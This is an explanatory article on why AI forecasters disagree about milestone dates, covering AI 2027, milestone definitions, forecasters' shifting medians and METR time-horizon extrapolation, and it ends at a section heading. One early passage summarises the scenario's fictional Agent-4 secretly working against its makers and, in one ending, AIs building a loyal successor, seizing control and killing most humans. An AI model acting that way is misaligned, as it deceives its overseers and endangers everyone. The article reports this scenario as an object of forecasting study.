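# Why AI forecasters disagree about the speed of automation and the dates of AI milestones

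## The milestones being forecast and what a median date means

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Company heads, academics, professional forecasters and a few small research groups make them. People who follow the same models and read the same test results have placed the automation of AI research, and then of most other work, anywhere from 2027 to the 2040s. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about how fast the technology is moving. A fair amount arises because forecasters attach their dates to different events, report different points of their probability distributions, and make different assumptions about what governments and companies will do.

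### The AI 2027 scenario

Much of the argument has been about *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Published on April 3, 2025, it tells a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake human experts within about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work at the AI Futures Project, a group he had founded. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster, worked on it with him, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable.

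The story follows a fictional market leader, OpenBrain. Through 2025 and 2026 its coding agents go from unreliable to useful, and by early 2026 they make its progress on algorithms 50% faster. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model. In March a successor, Agent-3, takes over coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues put its output at that of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed. By September Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research itself, and a year's worth of algorithmic progress takes about a week. In October an insider leaks evidence that Agent-4 is working against its makers, and a joint committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using it. The story has two endings, depending on what they decide. If they keep racing, the AIs design a superintelligent successor loyal to themselves, and by 2030 they run nearly everything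 and kill almost all humans. If they slow down, they spend a few months successfully moving to a safer design.

In a later interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that for the big items, such as the timeline and whether the AIs turn against people, the team tried to write down what it thought most likely. He was less confident about details such as the specific goals that the AIs end up with. He gave the scenario perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right about those, because any exact guess about them is probably wrong.

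### Four milestones and three awkward machines

The scenario passes through several thresholds, and forecasters now give each its own date.

The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder, or AC. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The choice is hypothetical. A company could have an AC and keep every engineer, because engineers and AI together may still beat AI alone. In the *AI 2027* scenario, for example, OpenBrain keeps its engineers after March 2027 to manage the teams of agents. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress, gives a numerical definition. An AI is an AC if, running on 5% of a present-day company's computing power and with no human coders, it could do the company's coding as fast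 as the human coders would without AI.

The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A SAR differs from an AC in its research taste, meaning its skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results.

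An AI that writes all of a company's code, flawlessly and overnight, but picks poor experiments is an AC and not a SAR. The company can build any experiment it likes, but it has a limited number of chips and will waste many of them unless a human with better taste chooses which experiments to run. OpenBrain is in this position from March to September 2027. Its enormous coding workforce speeds up algorithmic progress by only 4x, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labor.

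The third threshold is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's test for it extends beyond AI companies. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the system must be able to fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It does not have to automate them all at once, since there may not be enough chips.

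An AI that does AI research superbly but cannot run a legal case is a SAR but most likely not a TED-AI. The TED-AI test exempts 5% of remote jobs, so a weakness confined to litigation would not disqualify it. But an AI that cannot handle a long dispute, with a client who changes his mind and an opponent who hides things, will probably fail at much other work too. Forecasters disagree about how long such a gap in ability would last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects it to close quickly because a SAR can work on building better AIs. The AI Futures Project largely agrees, though it concedes that its model translates research ability into general ability only "very roughly".

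The last milestone is transformative AI, an older term that Ajeya Cotra used in a 2020 forecast for AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Unlike the other three, it is defined by AI's effect on the world rather than its abilities. An AI that could do every desk job but was used by few firms would be a TED-AI but not yet transformative. Even the fast scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues includes some lag between ability and effect. In October 2027 of that scenario, Agent-4 can already automate most white-collar jobs, but AI is doing only 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment is still within its historic range. Conversely, an AI that fails at many jobs might transform the economy through the few it does extremely well.

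The group has also changed its definitions while keeping the same or similar names. In April 2025 it was forecasting a "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone than the AC. According to *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*, the company had to be able to run 30 times as many agents as it had human research engineers, each working at 30 times human speed. The AC has no such requirement. The SAR of April 2025 also had to be faster and more numerous than the best human researchers, while the current SAR only has to match them. A 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder and a 2026 forecast for the AC are therefore not quite forecasts of the same thing, and the AC should come somewhat earlier.

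The wording of a question can shift the median date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task" was 2047, while the median for "all human occupations becoming fully automatable" was 2116. It is hard to see how both could be right, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and both questions are about what machines could do, not what employers will buy. The AI Futures Project suspects that most experts have not thought much about this kind of forecasting, and the 69-year gap is consistent with that suspicion.

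### Median, mode and percentile

Serious forecasters spread probability over many years rather than settling on a single date, and the date in the headline summarizes that spread. Here is an invented forecast, made in early 2025, for some milestone.

| Year of arrival | Chance of arriving then | Chance of having arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 16% | 20% |
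| 2028 | 14% | 34% |
| 2029 | 12% | 46% |
| 2030 | 10% | 56% |
| 2031 | 8% | 64% |
| 2032 | 6% | 70% |
| 2033 | 5% | 75% |
| 2034 | 4% | 79% |
| 2035 | 3% | 82% |
| 2036–2050 | 11% | 93% |
| After 2050, or never | 7% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, which is 2027. The median is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, and it falls in 2030. The two are consistent because 2027 can be the most likely year even though this forecaster sees an 80% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of it.

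The mode and the median differ because the distribution is skewed to the right, with a steep front and a long tail. Forecast dates for AI milestones tend to have this shape because a milestone can arrive any amount later than today but not earlier. Another reason is that companies have been increasing their spending on chips and researchers at a rate that, as Lifland told AXRP, they cannot keep up for many more years. If the milestone does not come during the spending boom, progress per year probably slows, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over decades.

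The team's real forecasts from April 2025 had the same shape. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's median was 2030, and his 80% interval (the 10th to the 90th percentile) ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. The interval extended four years before the median and more than twenty after it. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the forecast with him, gave 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2040. Forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave 2033, with a range of 2027 to beyond 2050. In all the model-based forecasts, 2027 was among the most likely years. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, a skeptical commentary, interprets the late ends of these ranges as a bet that something outside the models would greatly delay the milestone.

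A scenario could therefore have 2027 in its title even though its authors' medians were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began, but Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it had moved to 2028 by publication. The scenario kept its original date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and redating the whole story would have been annoying. Other members of the team, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about 80% of the futures the team could imagine were slower and about 20% were as fast or faster. The end of 2027 is at that point in the table. Because his percentile ranks speed, it differs from the 80th percentile of the *dates*, which is in 2035.

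Some newspapers have misreported forecasts by confusing these summaries. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) lists newspapers that compared the team's old mode with its new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. This overstated the shift in Kokotajlo's forecast by about a year. Several of the same newspapers also took the default output of the group's website for Kokotajlo's opinion, when it was the model run with Lifland's settings. A forecaster's own view can also differ from the model's output. In December 2025 the model with Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the AC, but Lifland set his own median at mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

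A median can also move without surprising news. Suppose 2027 ends and the milestone in the table has not arrived. The forecaster removes the 20% probability assigned to dates through 2027 and rescales the rest to total 100%, which moves the median from 2030 to 2031. The original forecast already implied this small shift if two or three years passed without the milestone.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

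Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has made its dates conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had been unclear about this before. The documents behind their model implied that they were allowing for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its authors were assuming there would be none. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), one of the supplements to the scenario, had already ruled out any "government or self-imposed slowdown". The November 2026 forecasts similarly assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

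A forecast of what will actually happen has to give some weight to regulation, a pause, or companies agreeing to hold back. All of these push dates later, and it is hard to think of a political event that would push them earlier than "as fast as feasible". For example, take the table as the conditional forecast, and suppose there is a 30% chance of a pause that delays everything by three years. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 falls from 20% to 14%, since arrival by then is now possible only if there is no pause. The chance by the end of 2030 falls from 56% to about 45%, so the median moves into 2031, even though the forecaster's beliefs about the technology have not changed.

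The condition makes these forecasts more useful for deciding whether to slow down, but harder to score afterwards. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 and, in the same article, call for an industry-wide pause to prevent it. If the industry pauses and no SAR arrives, nobody will be able to tell whether their forecast was right.

### The same year and different claims

Mowshowitz points out that people may mean different things by "timelines", including the time until an AI has some ability, until it changes the physical world, until humans are no longer involved in AI research, or until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome.

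Two forecasters who both say "2030" can be years apart on the technology if they are dating different milestones. One might mean the AC and expect research taste to take several more years after that, while the other means TED-AI and expects the AC by 2028. Conversely, forecasters who say 2028 and 2036 might agree about the technology. The first might be dating TED-AI on the assumption that nobody slows down, while the second is dating transformative AI and has allowed two years for a pause and six for firms to reorganize around the new machines. The second forecaster may well also think a TED-AI would be possible in 2028 if nobody held back.

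Small differences of opinion can look large when only medians are reported. In November 2026, everyone who wrote the AI Futures Project's update thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed things down. Mowshowitz put the chance under 50%, "but not so far under". Their medians would fall in different years, even though their probabilities might differ by only ten or fifteen percentage points. Within the team, the probabilities of a TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, which puts some members' medians in 2027 and others later.

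## Who has predicted what, and how the dates moved

The AI Futures Project moved its predicted dates later through most of 2025 and earlier through 2026. The largest change came in November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported on how fast the AI company Anthropic was progressing. Several forecasters outside the group also changed their dates that month. Other well-known forecasts date from the spring of 2026 or from 2025, so some of the disagreement exists because the forecasts were made at different times.

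### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) go back to 2018 and Lifland's to 2021, and the AI Futures Project has collected their medians in one list. Both now use AGI to mean TED-AI. Since December 2025 they have also given medians for the AC.

| Date of statement | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, AC | Lifland, AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
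| 2018 | about 2070 | – | – | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | – | – |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) | – | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | – | – |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | – | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| December 2025–January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
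| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

Some of these entries are approximate. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the group guesses that this corresponds to a median of 2070. The AGI dates for April 2026 are the previous medians minus a year and a half, which is how far both had moved according to the group. The group's posts give Lifland's first AC median as early 2032 in some places and mid-2032 in others.

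Kokotajlo's median fell to 2027 when he joined OpenAI in late 2022, and it stayed there for two years. Lifland's fell more slowly. In 2021 he discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracts people who expect AGI soon. He moved his forecast ten years earlier in 2022, after AI did better than he had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. He no longer remembers why he went from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but he thinks it was partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". That is a weak reason unless those people knew something he didn't, and it has probably influenced other forecasters too.

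During 2025 both men moved their forecasts later. Kokotajlo moved his to 2028 in February, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic, who estimated when AIs will top out on a benchmark and added time for everything the benchmark leaves out. In August he moved it to the end of 2029, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, but by August he judged that progress had been only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps even from the biggest training runs (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July, after the team corrected its model and after evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down ("downlift"). He moved it to 2035 in November because of early results from the group's next model. By January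 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was almost five years away, about as far off as it had been in December 2022.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the dates began to move earlier again, with both AC medians shifting by about a year and a half. The main cause was that METR's time horizon had grown faster than the team expected. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. In August Lifland and colleagues added two ways of forecasting the AC, one that extrapolates uplift (how many times faster people work with AI than without it) and one that extrapolates company revenue. Their dates moved only slightly earlier. At that time Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

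Less than three months later the team gave up those dates, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI had already sped up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In their model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, a speedup that large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They therefore now forecast a SAR in 2027, with a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In January, Lifland's median for TED-AI had been 2035.

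If Kokotajlo is still the most bullish of them, his median for TED-AI is probably back in 2027, where it was when he began writing the scenario. This doesn't mean he was right the first time. He moved his median away from 2027 mainly because of the argument about benchmarks, before the acceleration that brought him back.

The team produced the November forecast in a hurry, publishing it five days after METR published. The team warned that the modeling might contain errors but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusion. Its extrapolations put the SAR between February 2027 and mid-2028, with most in the second half of 2027.

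### The newspaper reports of January 2026

The press reported the move to later dates in January 2026, with some errors. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror all implied that the team had been confident that a major milestone would arrive in 2027. The team had never been confident of that. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror measured the change from the year the team had previously considered most likely.

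Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The newspapers correctly reported that the team's dates had moved later but misstated the original dates.

The team accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Still, a reporter could have found the correct version in a clarification that Kokotajlo and colleagues added to the scenario's opening page on November 22, 2025. About three months after the headlines about a delay, the team moved its dates earlier again, which made the reported delay seem even less like a settled change of mind.

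### Forecasters outside the group

In the autumn of 2025 Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, gave about a 6% chance that AI could match Nobel Prize winners across most fields by early 2027. The following spring, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He did so mainly because AIs were doing so well on huge software projects whose results are easy to check, including some that would take a person months or years.

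Greenblatt's median for what he calls "AI R&D parity" was early 2031. A company reaches parity when losing all its human AI researchers and engineers would hurt it less than going back to the AI of 2020. This is close to the definition of a SAR, and slightly easier to meet than full automation, where losing the humans would hardly slow the company down. Greenblatt said these numbers were uncertain. He had moved toward later dates in the week before publishing, just from thinking more about the question.

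Greenblatt also reported Cotra's medians: early 2030 for a similar research milestone, and mid-2032 for AI that could maintain and improve everything it depends on, including factories and mines. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that by early March her January predictions about software engineering already felt much too conservative. The day after METR's report came out, she pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. This is a projection of the trend, not a median forecast.

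Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. By superintelligence he meant AI so much better than humans at almost everything that people would have little chance of controlling it. TED-AI only has to match the top experts, so his estimate is compatible with the AI Futures Project's 35–65%. If the chance stayed at one in three every year, the cumulative probability would pass 50% in the summer of 2028. Christiano did not say that the yearly chance would stay constant, and it might not if AI speeds up its own development.

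His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, expects superintelligence by 2030 and defended that view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He had argued for the previous year and a half that AI models are less useful than they look because they lack basic abilities to learn, and he still thinks this limits what they can do today.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He says it would be "surprising to me but not shocking" if there were no slowdown and nothing close to a SAR had appeared by the end of 2028, so his median is probably in 2028. He thinks the November changes went in the right direction, but that some people overdid them by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks many of the changes came late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months and people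 shouldn't have needed METR to confirm it.

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but he later grew less comfortable with it. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that people were updating too quickly, partly because evidence about automating AI research does little to show whether the automated researchers can then master everything else. This view is compatible with METR's measurement.

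### Two longer forecasts

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has been one of the best-known defenders of later dates. In 2025 he predicted that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, or around 2045. By late November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). If "full automation" includes physical work, which is harder to automate, his forecast has moved earlier by more than the five years between those dates.

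The same conversation included Kokotajlo, and Patel was surprised by how much the two agreed. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance to a "software-only singularity" within three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. In this feedback loop, AIs get much better at AI research while using a fixed stock of chips, and each improvement helps to produce the next. Patel put Erdil's probability that AIs will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo's again above 50%.

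A disagreement of about 30 percentage points can put one forecaster's median at 2028 and another's at 2040, because a median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. Erdil expects progress to depend on slower things if the loop does not take off soon, and he spreads most of his probability over decades. If he raised his 20% to 50% and changed nothing else, and full automation followed soon after such AIs arrived, his median would jump from 2040 to about 2029. One report could move other people's medians by years for the same reason.

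Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, gave no median date for any of these milestones in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expected AI to take decades to transform the economy, because people and organizations adopt new technology slowly. A SAR in 2027 could be consistent with that, but they also rejected the picture of AI as an approaching superintelligence, so they disagree with Kokotajlo about much more than the speed of adoption.

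### The AI companies

By April 2025, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Jack Clark, one of its founders, confirmed in September that this was still roughly the company's view. Greenblatt gave this forecast a 6% chance of coming true. He noted in the Redwood Research analysis that Anthropic never attached a probability to it, and he assumed that the company meant about 50%. The forecast could still come true. Greenblatt would call it clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AIs obviously could not automate AI research, remote scientific work or most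 remote office jobs.

X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026), citing Axios, reported that by May 2026 Clark was giving his own probability of more than 60% for fully autonomous AI research and development by the end of 2028. Powerful AI would have to be able to do that, along with much else. If Clark still gave powerful AI a 50% chance by early 2027, a figure only a little above 60% would leave very little chance of it first arriving in the nearly two years after that. More likely, he had moved his forecast for powerful AI later without announcing it.

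The AI Futures Project gives some weight to company researchers who expect automation sooner than it does, even though companies that are raising money have an obvious reason to predict quick success. It reasons that if nobody at these companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to doubt one would arrive by then.

### The forecasts side by side

The table lists each forecaster's probability or date under its milestone. It labels a figure "median" only where the forecaster gave a median or where one follows directly from their other figures.

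| Forecaster | Date of statement | AI research automated (SAR or similar) | AI matches or beats experts at nearly everything | Industry or all work automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project team | November 2026 | likely in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 | – |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | slightly over 50% in 2027 | over 50% before 2029 | – |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | somewhat under 50% in 2027 | – | – |
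| Christiano | November 2026 | – | about 1 in 3 within a year | – |
| Patel | November 2026 | – | expected by 2030 | – |
| Tadepalli | November 2026 | – | unlikely in 2027 | – |
| Erdil | November 2026 | – | about 20% before 2029 | median 2040 |
| Clark | May 2026 | over 60% by end of 2028 | – | – |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | median early 2031 | median about mid-2034 | median late 2034 (industries behind AI, and war) |
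| Cotra | reported April 2026 | median early 2030 | – | median mid-2032 (industries behind AI) |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | – | late 2026 or early 2027 | – |
| Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | by April 2025 | – | within five years | – |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | – | – | decades, for economic transformation |

In the column for AI research, the dates given in April are about three years later than those given in November. Timing may explain much of this gap, since Greenblatt and Cotra gave their dates seven months before METR's report, and even Kokotajlo's date was still the end of 2028 in August. Timing cannot explain the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who gave their numbers in the same conversation.

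Subtracting one column from another usually overstates how long a forecaster expects the later milestone to take after the earlier one. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and TED-AI are about three and a half years apart, but if parity comes before 2035, he expects TED-AI to take only about another 1.75 years. Each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up, which pushes the later median back by more than the typical wait. He also thinks that if parity comes early, everything after it will probably go quickly too.

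## Extrapolating task length, and whether test results predict real work

One chart caused many of the changes to forecast dates in early 2026. METR plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date, and forecasters extend the line until it reaches the horizon they think a milestone requires. In its spring update, the AI Futures Project admitted that the chart has flaws but called it the best individual piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding.

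### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a slow trading simulator run 30 times faster on a graphics chip takes about eight hours.

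For most of the longer tasks METR paid skilled professionals to work against the clock, and it took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it had no successful attempt to go by, a researcher estimated the length. Each AI then tries every task several times, with the same instructions and tools as the humans, and a program scores the attempts, which METR sorts into passes and fails. AIs pass short tasks more often than long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to each model's results:

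p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in human time. METR chooses h and β to fit the model's record. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had an h of 59 minutes and a β of about 1. Those values give it a 20% chance of success on a four-hour task and an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes.

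The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a human, and AIs usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks overall, but it is much more reliable on some than on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and was erratic on the rest. METR's idea of a long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour math problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a manager could hand them to a thousand people.

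### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months (212 days) since 2019. The 80% horizon was four or five times shorter but grew at almost the same rate. Growth seemed to speed up in 2024, but they had too few models to be sure.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. Recent growth looked faster on the new tasks.

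| Models released | Doubling time, original test | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not run the oldest models on the new tasks, so both figures since 2019 use the same early results. The new tasks lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line steeper even though the models did not change. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A forecaster who fits the line from 2019 gets a doubling time of six or seven months, and one who fits it from 2024 gets about three months, even if they agree on everything else.

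Some of the apparent speed of AI progress may come from measuring it by task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AIs. A model that has just learned to do three-minute tasks will therefore soon manage 30-minute ones, so its horizon grows tenfold with little real improvement. Another tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours, is much harder. The GPT-4 models began at about three and a half minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour, so a trend line fitted from 2023 includes this easy stretch. Growth since early 2025 came after it and was not inflated in this way.

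### Models that outgrew the test

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists recent values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

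The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from five to sixty hours because the test has too few tasks that are hard enough for it. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged test nearly saturated. When METR added a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

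When a model nears the limit of what a test can measure, small choices in the analysis can greatly change the result. In March METR (2026) recalculated the Opus 4.6 result in several ways. Using only the private tasks cut the model's time horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because it had done very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) If growth is measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier, a 12-hour horizon implies a doubling about every three months, and a seven-hour horizon about every four.

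When METR counted Opus 4.6 as having passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though this improved its results. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. This is probably part of the reason Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated doubling time less than they affect the time horizons. In late November, the pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could all be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow. At four months per doubling, an error of that size shifts a forecast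 by about five months, which is small compared with the disagreements over what time horizon a milestone requires.

METR published a test with longer tasks on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially on tasks far longer than the old ones. METR had to estimate how long people would need for these tasks, and its estimates are rough. In its March analysis, it found that four out of five estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task it rates at 100 hours might easily take 25 or 400.

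### From a horizon to a date

To get a date, a forecaster works out how many more times the horizon has to double and multiplies by the time each doubling takes:

months to milestone = doubling time × log2(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Suppose that the best AI can do four-hour tasks and that a milestone requires 2,000-hour tasks, about a year of full-time work. The length of task it can do must grow 500-fold, which takes about nine doublings (2^9 = 512). That is about 36 months if each doubling takes four months, and about 49 if each takes 5.5. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last (3.6 months, then 3.2, and so on), the total falls from 36 months to about 25.

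| First doubling takes | Total if all doublings take the same time | Total if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 27 months | 18 months |
| 4 months | 36 months | 25 months |
| 5.5 months | 49 months | 34 months |
| 7 months | 63 months | 43 months |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the required horizon, raising the requirement from one year of work to two adds only one doubling. But forecasters' requirements have differed by much more than a factor of two. In the April 2025 forecasts of the superhuman coder milestone, Jurkovic's median requirement was an 80% horizon of a month and a half, and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland's requirement is about 80 times as long, which adds more than two years to the forecast at four months per doubling.

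The success rate behind the starting horizon also has to match the one the milestone requires. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is ten times its 80% horizon. A forecaster who starts from the 50% horizon but means work done with 80% reliability will predict the milestone more than a year too early.

The AI Futures Project changed two of these inputs in early 2026. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5, because version 1.1 showed faster growth and the newest models had matched that pace. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

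The simple formula shows roughly how much each change matters. Starting from that model's 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026, and assuming 2,000 working hours a year, Kokotajlo's old figures give 12.3 doublings over 68 months, ending in October 2031. The faster doubling time brings that date forward by about 18 months and the lower requirement by about six more, to September 2029. His published median for the AC moved less, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and both medians are earlier than the formula's corresponding dates. The group's full model allows for doubling times getting shorter and for AI speeding up its own development.

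Opus 4.6 was hardly better than GPT-5.2 by the 80% measure, so Kokotajlo must have been impressed by something that measure does not capture. His lower requirement is a judgment about how useful an AI with a given score will be, so measuring horizons more precisely would not have settled whether it is right.

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and expected the 50% horizon to reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is fewer than four doublings short of that. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon would reach 167 hours around May 2027, or around August 2027 starting from the stricter reading of seven hours. Both dates are more than a year before the start of the range Kwa and colleagues forecast.

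### Whether the doublings will get shorter

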